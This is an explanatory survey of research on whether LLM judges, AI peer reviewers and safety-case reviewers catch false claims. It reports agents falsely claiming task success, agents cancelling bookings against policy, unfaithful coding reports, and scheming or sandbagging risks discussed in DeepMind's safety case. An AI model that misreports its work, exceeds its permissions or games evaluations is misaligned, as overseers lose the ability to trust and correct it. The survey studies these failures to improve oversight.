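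A second dataset, AppWorld, needs no phrase search because its agents write "success" or "fail" into a database when they finish. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had written "success". This figure has limited generality because the agents used older models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. Advani also excluded runs that stopped without reporting anything, and two of the four agent designs because they always report success when they finish.

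### How well judges spotted false success

Advani tested five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on about 300 tau2-bench trajectories. He combined each judge's verdict and confidence into a suspicion score, which ranged from near 0 for a confident "completed" to near 1 for a confident "not completed".

The main result is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores 0.5. Because the AUROC requires no cut-off, it measures how well a judge separates the two groups, regardless of how lenient the judge is.

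With a plain request for a verdict, the five judges had AUROCs between 0.478 and 0.576. The best result under any prompt variation was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the scores follow the normal curves of signal detection theory, an AUROC of 0.64 corresponds to a d' of about 0.51, close to the JUPE judges' d' of 0.54 without explanations.

Advani also trained simple classifiers to recognise false success from the words and word pairs in a trajectory. They do not understand the task or check anything against the database, but they scored about 0.83 on tasks outside their training data. A larger neural network did no better. Scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when Advani trained a classifier on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

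The word-frequency result shows that the trajectories contain clues that the judges missed or misread. It is less clear how far those clues concern false claims. Advani used completion phrases to identify false successes, so every false success in the data contains one, whereas a true success may not. Removing the 30 most informative terms lowered the result only from 0.940 to 0.939, but in that test the classifier had seen other runs of the same tasks in training. The classifier also learned from labelled examples, which the judges did not have.

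### Flaws in the judge tests

Part of the evidence against judges comes from AppWorld, where GPT-4o's best score was 0.537. That test compared false successes with honest failures. The agent failed in both cases, so a judge that assessed task completion perfectly would give both the same verdict and score about 0.5. GPT-4o's score therefore doesn't show that judges fail. Some of the other scores were well below 0.5, which means the judge rated false successes as more complete than honest failures. These scores suggest a bias towards some kinds of trajectory, but they don't measure how well judges tell success from failure. For the same reason, the AppWorld classifier's score of 0.95 shows only that it can predict which failed runs will report success.

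There is another problem with the claim that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. Advani reports that if people review the 10% of runs each method ranks as most suspicious, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the judge finds 13%. But 50% of the runs reviewed for the classifier are false successes, compared with 58% for the judge. If people reviewed the same number of runs from the same set for each method, the judge would have found more false successes than the classifier.

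These numbers cannot come from the same mix of runs. The number of false successes found must be the same whether one counts them as a share of all false successes or as a share of the reviewed runs, which gives:

share of false successes found × share of false successes in the data = share of reviewed runs that are false successes × share of runs reviewed

The share of false successes in the classifier's data is 0.50 × 0.10 / 0.72, or about 7%. In the judge's data it is 0.58 × 0.10 / 0.13, or about 45%. When 45% of runs are false successes, reviewing 10% of the runs can find at most 22% of them. The judge therefore found 13% out of a possible 22%, while the classifier could have found all the false successes in its data. AUROC does not depend on this share, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.83 still holds, but the "four to eight times" claim does not.

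The reported ceiling of 0.65 is also imprecise. With roughly 95 false successes and 105 true ones, an AUROC of 0.64 has a margin of error of about ±0.08 by a standard approximation. That range excludes good performance, but it does not rule out judges scoring above 0.65.

Advani's question to the judges may also have lowered their scores. He asked whether the agent completed the user's task, but in some tau2-bench tasks the correct response is to refuse. A judge that answers "not completed" after a correct refusal has interpreted the question reasonably but is marked wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that in the original tau-bench, a successful run and a failed one can end in the same polite hand-off, so the conversation alone may not show whether the agent succeeded. These problems are unlikely to fully explain the low scores, because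 Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored only 0.632 when Advani gave it the task specification, including the list of expected actions.

A low AUROC also doesn't show that a judge believes the agent. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, the judge had an AUROC of only 0.433 on tau-bench, but it rated nearly every run a likely failure. It assigned an average failure probability of 0.955 to successful runs and 0.937 to failed ones. Measuring belief requires knowing how often judges accept failed runs.

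### How often judges accept failed runs

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) measured that rate on the airline and retail tasks of tau2-bench. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, acted as agents in 2,160 episodes. GPT-4.1-mini was also the judge. It read the conversation and the log of tool calls, but not the company's policy or the expected outcome.

The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that failed the benchmark's own check, a false acceptance rate of 92.3%. It rejected 17 of the 1,153 that succeeded. These rates give a d' of about 0.76 and a decision criterion of about −1.8, which is far more lenient than the −0.84 of the JUPE judges with plain justifications. When the judge assessed an episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so its leniency was not random.

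The benchmark's check also makes mistakes, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the episodes by hand, without seeing any automated verdict. After the results were weighted to represent the full set, their labels for whether the agent had handled the request correctly matched the benchmark's verdicts in 81.8% of episodes and the judge's in 58.4%. The judge passed about 92% of the episodes that the humans failed, based on the weighted figures, so errors in the benchmark do not explain the judge's leniency.

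Missing text doesn't explain this result either. Im's main test shortened long tool results and long conversations, but repeating it on the 120 labelled episodes with the complete text changed the judge's agreement with the humans by at most two points. This makes it less likely that shortened text explains Advani's results. In his appendix, Advani describes cutting tool results to 300 characters when turning trajectories into text, but he doesn't specify whether the judges read the shortened version.

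In 11 of the labelled episodes, the agent changed the database when the policy required it to refuse, for example by cancelling a booking that the customer had no right to cancel. The GPT-4.1-mini judge passed all 11, with or without the policy document. Im also tried GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol as judges on the labelled episodes. Without the policy, the strongest model still passed 6 of the 11. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the episodes that the agent had handled correctly.

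In these 11 cases, the judge wrongly accepts that the agent had permission to act, though the agent did take the action it reported. Such cases also expose a weakness in Advani's labels. His phrase search would class them as false successes, because the run failed and the closing message reports a completed action. Human reviewers agreed with his labels on 91.5% of the 200 failures they checked, but the study does not report how often the agent had taken the action it described.

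### Results from other tasks and newer judges

Nobody has yet repeated Advani's exact comparison with a full set of current frontier judges. Im's small test with GPT-5.6 Sol is the closest. Related studies suggest that whether a judge believes an agent's account depends heavily on the evidence the judge sees.

Judges do much better on AgentRewardBench, a set of expert-labelled web-browsing trajectories. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a small model called Kev-4B reached an AUROC of 0.887, compared with about 0.92 for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 0.93 for a Claude Opus judge. These scores do not contradict Advani's, because the test covers all failures, including those in which the agent admits defeat or visibly gets stuck, and these look less like successes than false successes do.

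Researchers reported in January 2026 that judges of web agents tend to follow the agent's stated reasoning even when the recorded actions and observations contradict it.

Graders judge an agent's work more reliably when they check the final state directly than when they read the trajectory. *OpenComputer* (2026) scored 120 runs by agents that operate desktop software. A language-model judge that searched the trajectory for relevant steps matched human annotators on 95 runs, while a program that read the application's state matched them on 113.

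*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested the effect of an agent's own account most directly, using patches (code changes) that 21 coding agents had written for 100 real software issues. Each judge assessed the same patch with the agent's final message, with a placebo, and with neither. The final message did not make any of the three judges in the main analysis (GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash) accept more failed patches, contrary to Li's expectation.

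Li's experiment is the best evidence that newer judges do not simply believe what an agent says about its work. In JUPE, by contrast, explanations made most judges more lenient. Newer models may be less easily swayed, or code may be easier to assess than an image. Li's judges could see the entire patch, so they could at least partly check the agent's claims. The experiment gives no reason to expect the same resistance when a judge has only the agent's word that it issued a refund.

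The quality of the work itself can still mislead a judge. Li found that judges were more likely to accept a failed patch if it came from a more capable agent, even among failed patches for the same issue. The pattern held across 35 coding agents and again in a follow-up with eight configurations of another coding system. One possible reason is that better agents' mistakes are harder to see. Li counts a patch as failed if it fails the repository's tests, but those tests sometimes reject good code, so a few of the apparent false acceptances may be correct.

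*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows why a judge's catch rate alone can be misleading. Mohammadi built a simulated refund desk, had a script handle 100 cases correctly, and then inserted one fault into each of several copies of those runs. In four of the six fault types, such as skipping the eligibility check, the final reply to the customer did not change. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs at the same rate, so it had not detected the faults.

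The same judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs when it saw every step and was told to check each one. But it was still poor at checking the agent's reply to the customer. In 50 runs, Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to that reply. The judge flagged one of the promises every time, but it caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. Because the model was small and the faults were artificial, these results don't show how often a current grader would make this mistake.

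The best estimate for a current model comes from Yang and colleagues, who gave GPT-6 Astra the coding agents' reports and the records of the work and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" It flagged 59.7% of the unfaithful claims and 4.2% of the faithful ones. Treating each flag as a rejection gives a d' of about 2.0 and a criterion of about −0.74. GPT-6 Astra separated true claims from false ones far better than the JUPE judges did, but its high threshold for objecting meant that it missed four in ten unfaithful claims.

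One of them was a report that a list had "infinite scroll", when the code loaded more entries only after the user pressed a button. Yang and colleagues' detector caught the discrepancy. It uses the same model, but gives the model their classification of common misreports and makes it compare each claim with the records. The detector flagged 87.0% of unfaithful claims and 2.2% of faithful ones. The same team wrote the classification and labelled the test data, so the detector may have scored better because both reflect the same view of what counts as unfaithful.

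Evaluators normally ask a grader whether the agent completed the task, not whether its report contains false claims, so the grader has to decide for itself whether to check the report. In routine grading, graders could therefore miss more than the 40% of false claims that GPT-6 Astra missed when it was looking for them.

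## Do AI reviewers question the claims in research papers and safety arguments?

A research paper, like an agent's closing message, reports work the reader did not see. A reviewer usually gets no logs or raw data and often can't tell from the text whether anyone ran the experiments. Safety arguments for AI systems raise the same problem, because much of their evidence comes from tests developers run on their own models.

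AI reviewers already take part in real decisions. In the first round of review, the AAAI 2026 conference gave each submission two human reviews and one by a language model, according to *When AI reviews science* (2026). Many human reviewers also seem to use AI. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites an analysis of ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, in which a detector classed about 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, so that figure is approximate.

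### AI reviewers and fabricated papers

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI reviewers would accept papers about experiments that never took place. GPT-5 wrote roughly 100 papers in each of six presentation styles, all on topics in AI research, and made up all the results.

Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed the papers. Each model read a paper once, wrote comments and scored it on a shared rubric. The reviewers saw only the paper and had no tools, so they could not search the literature or run code. The papers contained no hidden instructions to the reviewers, and GPT-5 did not revise them in response to reviews.

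Jiang and colleagues counted a paper as accepted by the panel if the average of its three overall scores reached a threshold. They set the threshold by running the same reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. A threshold of 7 came closest to reproducing the conference's acceptance rate of 31.7%. They also used a lower threshold of 6.667, chosen so that papers scoring at least that much had an estimated chance of 50% or more of being accepted by the human reviewers.

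At the threshold of 7, the panel accepted an average of 47% of the fabricated papers, ranging from 32% to 67% depending on the style. At the lower threshold, it accepted an average of 64%, ranging from 49% to 82%. The panel was most lenient towards papers that reported extraordinary improvements over earlier methods, which a sceptical reader might have treated as a warning.

The 82% figure highlighted in the abstract is sensitive to the choice of threshold. With three whole-number scores, averages of 7 and 6.667 correspond to totals of 21 and 20, so the thresholds differ by one point from one reviewer. Lowering the threshold by that point raised acceptance by 15 to 18 percentage points in every style, so many papers were right at the boundary. The comparison with real submissions is more informative. At a threshold that should accept about a third of real ICLR papers, the panel accepted almost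 half of the fabricated ones.

Every acceptance in *BadScientist* is a false acceptance, but the study doesn't show how much the made-up results contributed. Unlike JUPE, it has no comparison condition, such as the same paper with real results. Many real submissions are badly written or unimportant, so a polished paper on a sensible topic might outscore them for reasons unrelated to its claims.

The reviewers also had little chance of detecting a well-made fabrication. A careful reader can catch contradictory numbers or a gap in a proof, but not an invented result that fits the rest of the paper, because the paper alone is not enough to establish that the experiment took place. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers able to search the literature or run code might do better.

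### Concerns that did not affect the score

The reviewers sometimes noticed that something was wrong. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify whether each written review raised a concern about the paper's integrity. At least one of the three reviewers raised one for 30.6% to 51.7% of the papers, depending on the style. Nearly all of these concerns came from o3. The other two models raised them for at most 8.2% of the papers in any style.

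o3 often recommended acceptance even when it raised a concern. It gave acceptance-level scores to between 25.8% and 52.0% of the papers it had flagged, depending on the style, and to about a third across all six styles. The rates for o4-mini and GPT-4.1 range from 0% to 100%, but the percentages imply that each model flagged only one to seven papers per style, which is too few for the rates to be reliable.

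A human reviewer might reasonably recommend accepting a paper while still asking to see the code. At a conference, though, the authors would normally have to respond, and an area chair would read the exchange. In this experiment nobody responded, and the decision depended only on the scores, so the concern had no effect. Jiang and colleagues propose requiring a senior reviewer's approval before a flagged paper can be accepted. Merely instructing the reviewers to check for fabrication produced more concerns but also more acceptances.

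OpenAI has since replaced all three reviewer models, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with current ones. Researchers have evaluated newer AI reviewers in other ways. For example, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites a 2026 evaluation of how well AI reviewers assess soundness for the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The *BadScientist* rates are best read as results for 2025 models that had only the text of the paper.

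### What human reviewers missed

Human reviewers accept unchecked claims too. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a prestigious AI conference. It reported 100 citations to nonexistent works in 53 papers. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) then classified the citations by how they were wrong.

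Ansari found that 66 of the 100 citations were entirely invented, with authors, titles and publication details that matched no real work. Another 27 mixed real and false details, such as real authors with the wrong title. Some should have been easy to spot, such as one that listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others" and another that cited John Smith and Jane Doe. Others would have passed a quick check because they included a working link, though it led to a different paper.

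The claim that a cited work exists went unchallenged here, though it is much easier to check than an experiment because anyone can search for the title. The reviewers probably missed these citations because they did not look them up, which is understandable when a paper has dozens of references and the reviewer's main task is to assess the research.

The count does not show how human reviewers compare with AI ones. It leaves out any papers with false citations that the reviewers rejected, so the 1% of scanned papers with such citations is not a false acceptance rate. A paper with one false citation may be otherwise sound, whereas every result in the *BadScientist* papers was invented. Some of the NeurIPS reviewers may also have used AI. The count itself is a little uncertain, since it comes from a company with a commercial interest in the problem and GPTZero's page, as Ansari notes, also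 gives the number of papers as 51. A fair comparison would give the same fabricated papers to human reviewers, which Jiang and colleagues did not do.

### Safety cases and defeaters

In peer review, a claim that nobody questions usually stands. Safety engineers have developed a stricter approach for systems that could kill people if they fail. They write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Its main claim, such as "this train is safe to operate on this line", rests on narrower claims, which rest on evidence such as test results. Leading AI developers now include safety cases in their safety policies.

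A defeater is a stated reason why part of a safety case may fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim without showing that it is false. Suppose an airline claims that its customer-service agent never issues unauthorised refunds, because it issued none in 1,000 test conversations. A record of an unauthorised refund from real use would rebut the claim. Finding that no simulated customer had asked for a refund would undercut it, because the tests would then provide no evidence either way.

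Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out rules for handling defeaters in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a method of the same name. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that while a defeater remains unresolved, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, up to the main claim. The case is incomplete until its authors have either refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt, meaning a risk they acknowledge and are willing to tolerate.

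The Assurance 2.0 rule reverses the default in most automated grading, where an LLM judge can doubt an answer and still pass it, as o3 did with a third of the papers it had flagged. Under the rule, o3's concerns would have blocked acceptance until someone had dealt with them.

The rule applies only to defeaters that someone has identified, so authors could satisfy it by not looking for any. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require a systematic, documented search for defeaters as part of the case. They also recommend writing a counter-case, which argues for the opposite of the main claim, partly because people who build a case for their own system are prone to confirmation bias. The protection this rule gives depends on how well and how independently people search, and on which doubts they are willing to accept.

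### Language models as safety-case reviewers

Language models are an attractive way to extend that search. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Human reviewers of long cases may check the presentation rather than the argument.

Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now outdated, to review four assurance cases, which are structured like safety cases but can also cover properties such as security. One case was for a pump that delivers painkillers and another was for part of Baidu's self-driving software. The models rated each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (completely flawed) on four criteria, such as whether the evidence supports the main claim. With three kinds of prompt and five repetitions, the models produced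 960 reviews.

The models found the cases moderately flawed on average, so they did not simply approve everything. The average ratings for each model, prompt and criterion all fell between 2.5 and 3.75. But the models hardly agreed on which cases were worse. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Across the twelve combinations of prompt and criterion, it ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine of the twelve values were negative.

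Some of the comments were useful. DeepSeek-R1 pointed out that the pump's safety case gave no support for its claim that "overinfusion" (giving the patient too much of the drug) "is mitigated", and suggested adding test results, a hazard analysis or clinical data. The prompt for that review gave the model step-by-step instructions for looking for unsupported claims. One of the researchers scored all the reviews for how informative they were, from 1 (best) to 5. Reviews from step-by-step prompts averaged between 1.1 and 2.05, and those from a plain prompt between 2.65 and 3.65. With every kind of prompt, the models sometimes invented problems or referred to parts of the case that did not exist.

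These results can't show whether the models accepted too much, because Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the flaws in each case and so could not count what the models missed. Pointing out that a claim has no evidence is also fairly easy, because the gap is visible in the structure of the document. It is harder to notice that the evidence given for a claim does not support it.

### Language models as writers of defeaters

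A safety team can ask a model for objections to a safety argument, called defeaters, instead of a verdict. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed about 170 defeaters that a language model had written in an earlier study by Viger and colleagues. They concerned two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beam. Two safety experts had rated three parts of each defeater: what the flaw is, where in the case it occurs, and why it matters. Each part scored 0 if it was missing or unacceptable, 1 if generic, and 2 if specific and reasonable.

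The experts thought fairly well of the model's reasoning. Each gave 67% to 73% of the defeaters in each set the top rating for the "why" part, and almost none received a 0. One defeater was that the collider's case relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam loss and assumed that it would always give a warning in time. Readers can easily accept an assumption like this because nobody has questioned it.

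However, the experts often disagreed about which defeaters were good. For the cruise-control set, they gave the same "why" rating to 42 of the 75 defeaters, or 56%. Because both gave mostly 2s, they would have agreed on about 57% by chance, so Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) is −0.02. The highest kappa for any part of either set was 0.44. Rohlinger and colleagues respond by training a classifier to predict the ratings, mainly to make them more consistent. The classifier can save experts time, but it can't establish that an objection is correct.

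The ratings measure how well the model stated its objections, but not how many important defeaters it missed, which matters most if the aim is to avoid accepting a bad case. Weak objections are also a problem, because the Assurance 2.0 rule requires someone to resolve every defeater. A model that writes 170 of them, many generic, creates a lot of work and could make the serious ones easy to miss.

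### What people found in DeepMind's safety case

For comparison, a human review of a real AI safety case shows what a thorough search can find. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a case that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. They argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which means knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use that knowledge. They tested the model for both abilities and concluded that it lacked them.

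*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that safety case using the Assurance 2.0 method. Six people spent about one day a week on the review for three months. They first read the case independently and wrote down their doubts. Two of them later went through every step of the argument, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. The published list contains 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already acknowledged.

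One of the most important findings concerned the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind needed this premise to argue that a model under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally stealthy. Its diagram of the argument listed "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph in the paper stating that oversight of employees had historically been sufficient. A reader who trusted the label would have accepted a claim with almost no support.

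The reviewers also offered counterexamples to the premise. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Only the second clearly fits the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which requires losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths. Both were accidents, so DeepMind could answer by limiting the premise to deliberate sabotage, but they contradict the premise as DeepMind worded it.

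The reviewers found other defeaters by looking closely at the tests. DeepMind used 11 tests of situational awareness, but 9 of them checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task, so the reviewers concluded that there were really about three distinct tests. They judged that only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to the claim. DeepMind had acknowledged that a model might deliberately perform badly on such tests, but had not ruled this out.

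Barrett and colleagues concluded that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these tasks, and weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. They did not argue that the model was dangerous. They also praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

The review has its own limits. The team held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, but could not establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. Bloomfield helped create the method the team applied, and some of the criticisms are about departures from that method's preferred format. The team had little contact with DeepMind, so it could not find out whether unpublished evidence would have resolved some of the defeaters.

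An AI reviewer with only the published paper could in principle have found many of the same problems. The missing examples and near-identical tests are visible in the text, and the reviewer may well know about Knight Capital from its training. But it could not have determined how DeepMind oversees its models without internal records.

Hardly anyone seems to have measured how often AI reviewers accept flawed safety cases for frontier models. The two studies above used cases from medicine, cars, computing and particle physics, and neither measured false acceptance. A test could start from the DeepMind review, but half of the review's defeaters already appear in DeepMind's own paper, where an AI reviewer could copy them, and the review may be in newer models' training data. A better test would use matched pairs of unpublished cases, one with adequate evidence for a claim and one without it,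 and count how often the reviewer accepts each kind.

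## Why do graders accept claims that the evidence does not support?

A judge that accepts the airline agent's claim of a refund it never issued may have done so because the wording was confident, because it checked only the evidence the agent pointed to, or because its input did not show that the database had no record of the refund. Each cause needs a different remedy. Researchers can distinguish them by changing one part of the judge's input and checking whether the verdict changes.

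| Possible cause | Change to the input | Result if the cause is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that sounds like success | Rewrite only the closing message | The grader accepts the same failed work more often |
| Checking inside the author's frame | Add a test that the author didn't choose | The grader notices the error |
| A lower bar for acceptance | Add a supporting explanation to right and wrong answers | The grader accepts more of both |
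| Missing evidence | Add the missing record | The grader begins to separate true claims from false ones |
| A general tendency to agree | Ask whether the claim is false instead of whether it is true | The grader tends to say yes to both questions |
| Too many requirements at once | Ask about one requirement at a time | The grader finds violations that it had passed over |

Several causes can operate in the same verdict, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others.

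### Wording that sounds like success

Advani argues that judges treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent finished the task. He compared customer-service conversations containing completion phrases, such as "has been processed", with those containing admissions, such as "I cannot". GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3-70B rated the conversations with completion phrases 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1. Advani reports that this gap holds whatever the actual outcome.

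The gap alone doesn't show that the wording caused the higher ratings. An agent that writes "I cannot process this refund" has usually failed, and a judge is right to give it a low rating. These conversations may also differ in other ways, such as by including a transfer to a human. When Advani removed the explicit markers of failure, the gap was still 0.25 to 0.36, so the admissions explain little of it. The remaining possible explanations are the completion phrases and other differences between the two groups.

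A small experiment in Advani's appendix isolates the effect of wording better. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures to confidently report success, and left the tool calls and their results unchanged. In one example, "I'm unable to process this refund" became a promise of a credit within three to five business days. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 conversations that had contained explicit admissions (24%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 39%. Wording alone can therefore mislead a judge, but about three quarters of the verdicts stayed the same even when the closing message lied about the outcome.

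Confident closing messages explain some false acceptances, but not why Advani's judges were so poor at separating successful runs from failed ones. Deleting the closing message raised the AUROC of four of the five judges by between 0.004 and 0.076 and lowered the fifth's by 0.022. The best AUROC was still only 0.640 without the closing message, and 0.605 without any of the agent's prose.

The AppWorld judges were given only a list of app calls, with no closing message. Advani suggests that they treated a long list as a sign that the task was finished. His call counts only partly support this. On the hardest tasks, false successes had more calls than honest failures (51 against 34 on average), but on the easiest tasks they had fewer (23 against 37). A judge that favoured long lists would have rated the honest failures higher on the easiest tasks. A more direct test would be to add harmless,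 irrelevant calls to the same run and check whether the judge's rating changes.

### Checking inside the author's frame

Other judges check a solution, but only in the way the solver suggests. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a weaker model judge a stronger model's solutions to programming-contest problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees several example pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns each input into its output, and applies the rule to a new grid. The judge can't see the correct output for the new grid, but it can test any proposed rule on the example pairs.

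Elasky and colleagues then used Claude Opus to classify how the judges had reached their verdicts. It classified 89% to 100% of the false acceptances on ARC as what they call frame inheritance, in which the judge adopts the solver's rule and goes through the solver's own worked examples without checking the rule against the held-out grid (the one the solver has to complete). The percentage varied across two pairs of models and four formats, which differed in whether the judge also read the solver's defence or a critic's assessment. Each combination of model pair and format had between 10 and 33 false acceptances.

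In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 judged Claude Opus 4.6's answer to a puzzle. The solver's claimed rule was that the output had four quadrants, with the original input at the top left and bottom right, a horizontal mirror image at the top right, and a vertical mirror image at the bottom left. The judge compared rows of the answer with rows of the input and marked them correct. This confirmed that the answer followed the solver's rule, but could not show that the rule was right. In one solved example with an input of the same size, the bottom-right quadrant of the output was not a copy of the input. The judge never compared the two, and accepted an answer with 165 wrong cells.

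The judge was capable of making the missing check. In another run, a critic questioned whether the input should appear more than once. The critic later dropped the objection, but the judge checked it against all five solved examples and rejected the answer.

On code, the judges' mistakes were more varied. For two of the three judges, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B, Claude Opus classed 92% to 100% of false acceptances as shortcuts, meaning that the judge relied on the text without verifying it. Most often, the judge restated the solver's claims as if that were a check. The third judge, Qwen3.5-35B, also took shortcuts, but 9% to 51% of its false acceptances involved frame inheritance, depending on the format.

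A judge can also accept a wrong program after testing it, if the tests are too easy to expose the mistake. In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. A node's subtree size is the number of nodes at or below it, so the root contributes n and each of the other n − 1 nodes contributes at least 1. The smallest possible total is therefore 2n − 1, but the submitted program rejected only totals below n. With three nodes, it would try to build a tree with a total of 3, although the minimum is 5. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B, traced the three sample inputs in the problem statement and one trivial case. All four worked, and it declared the construction "Verified with traces". The program passed only 4 of 10 hidden tests.

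The percentages for frame inheritance need some caution because Claude Opus was the only reviewer and no human checked its labels. Its instructions also differed for right and wrong verdicts, so it knew which reasoning had failed and could look for faults in it. The label also partly restates the error, because a judge that had worked out the correct rule would seldom accept a wrong grid. Almost any false acceptance on ARC will therefore lack an independent derivation. A study could test whether the author's frame causes the error by giving judges the same wrong answer with either the author's examples or randomly chosen ones.

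The code judges' prompt may have made them more lenient. It included instructions to treat the solver's defence as biased, but also to lean towards "correct" when in doubt.

### A lower bar for acceptance

A supporting explanation can also lead a judge to accept an answer on less evidence. In JUPE, explanations shifted the judges' decision criterion towards acceptance, making them readier to accept answers that the image contradicted. Their discriminability, or ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, did not clearly change. The judges were evidently still using the images, because discriminability fell in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and condition when Cai and colleagues gave 11 judges blank images instead.

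A lower bar should let through more right answers as well as more wrong ones. The ARC results show the same pattern, but with an added benefit. Opus 4.5 judged the same 119 answers with and without the solver's defence of them. The percentages that Elasky and colleagues report work out to these counts:

| | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 19 of 47 | 33 of 47 |
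| Right answers rejected | 25 of 72 | 3 of 72 |

In signal detection terms, the judge's criterion fell from about −0.08 to −1.13, while its discriminability rose from about 0.64 to 1.20. The defence made the judge far more lenient but also helped it recognise right answers, perhaps because following a stated rule is easier than working one out from the grids. These figures are rough because they come from one judge and a small set of puzzles. They do show that hiding explanations can cause errors as well as prevent them, since here it would have prevented 14 false acceptances and caused 22 false rejections.

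### Missing evidence

A judge can avoid every mistake described so far and still accept a false claim if its prompt contains no evidence about whether the claim is true. We would then expect it to accept true and false versions of the claim equally often. Mohammadi's judge did this when the final reply didn't reveal a fault, and stopped only when it was given the individual steps and told to check them.

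A more capable judge can help when the evidence is visible. In Elasky and colleagues' study, the judges could read each program in full, and a larger judge from the same family was much better at assessing the programs.

Advani concludes that the judges that did badly on tau2-bench had the information and failed to use it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 also received the list of expected actions, it could compare them with the record of what the agent had done, but its AUROC rose only from 0.576 to 0.632. Missing evidence was therefore probably not the main reason for the judges' poor performance.

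### A general tendency to agree

People who answer surveys tend to agree with statements regardless of what they believe. Psychologists call this acquiescence bias. If language models had the same bias, it would be a simple explanation for false acceptance.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for this bias, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. The models answered questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish, such as whether a sentence is a definition. Braun asked each question in several forms: a neutral choice between two options, a yes-or-no question about the first option, and questions asking whether the model agreed or disagreed with that option. The models had to reply with one word.

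Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means, and found no general tendency to agree. In English, turning the neutral choice into a yes-or-no question increased the number of answers against the first option by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. In German and Polish, the wording affected the answers but without a clear pattern. Four of the five models also appeared to answer "no" more often in English when asked whether they disagreed, although "no" then meant accepting the statement.

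The evidence from the disagreement questions is weaker than it looks, because Braun compares the "no" answers with the wrong baseline. A model that says it does not disagree has accepted the first option, so its "no" answers should be compared with how often it chose the first option in the neutral version. Braun compares them with how often it chose the second. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times out of 3,394 in the neutral version. If it were consistent, it would have answered "no" to the disagreement question about as often, but it did so only 1,476 times. All five models answered "no" less often than they had chosen the first option.

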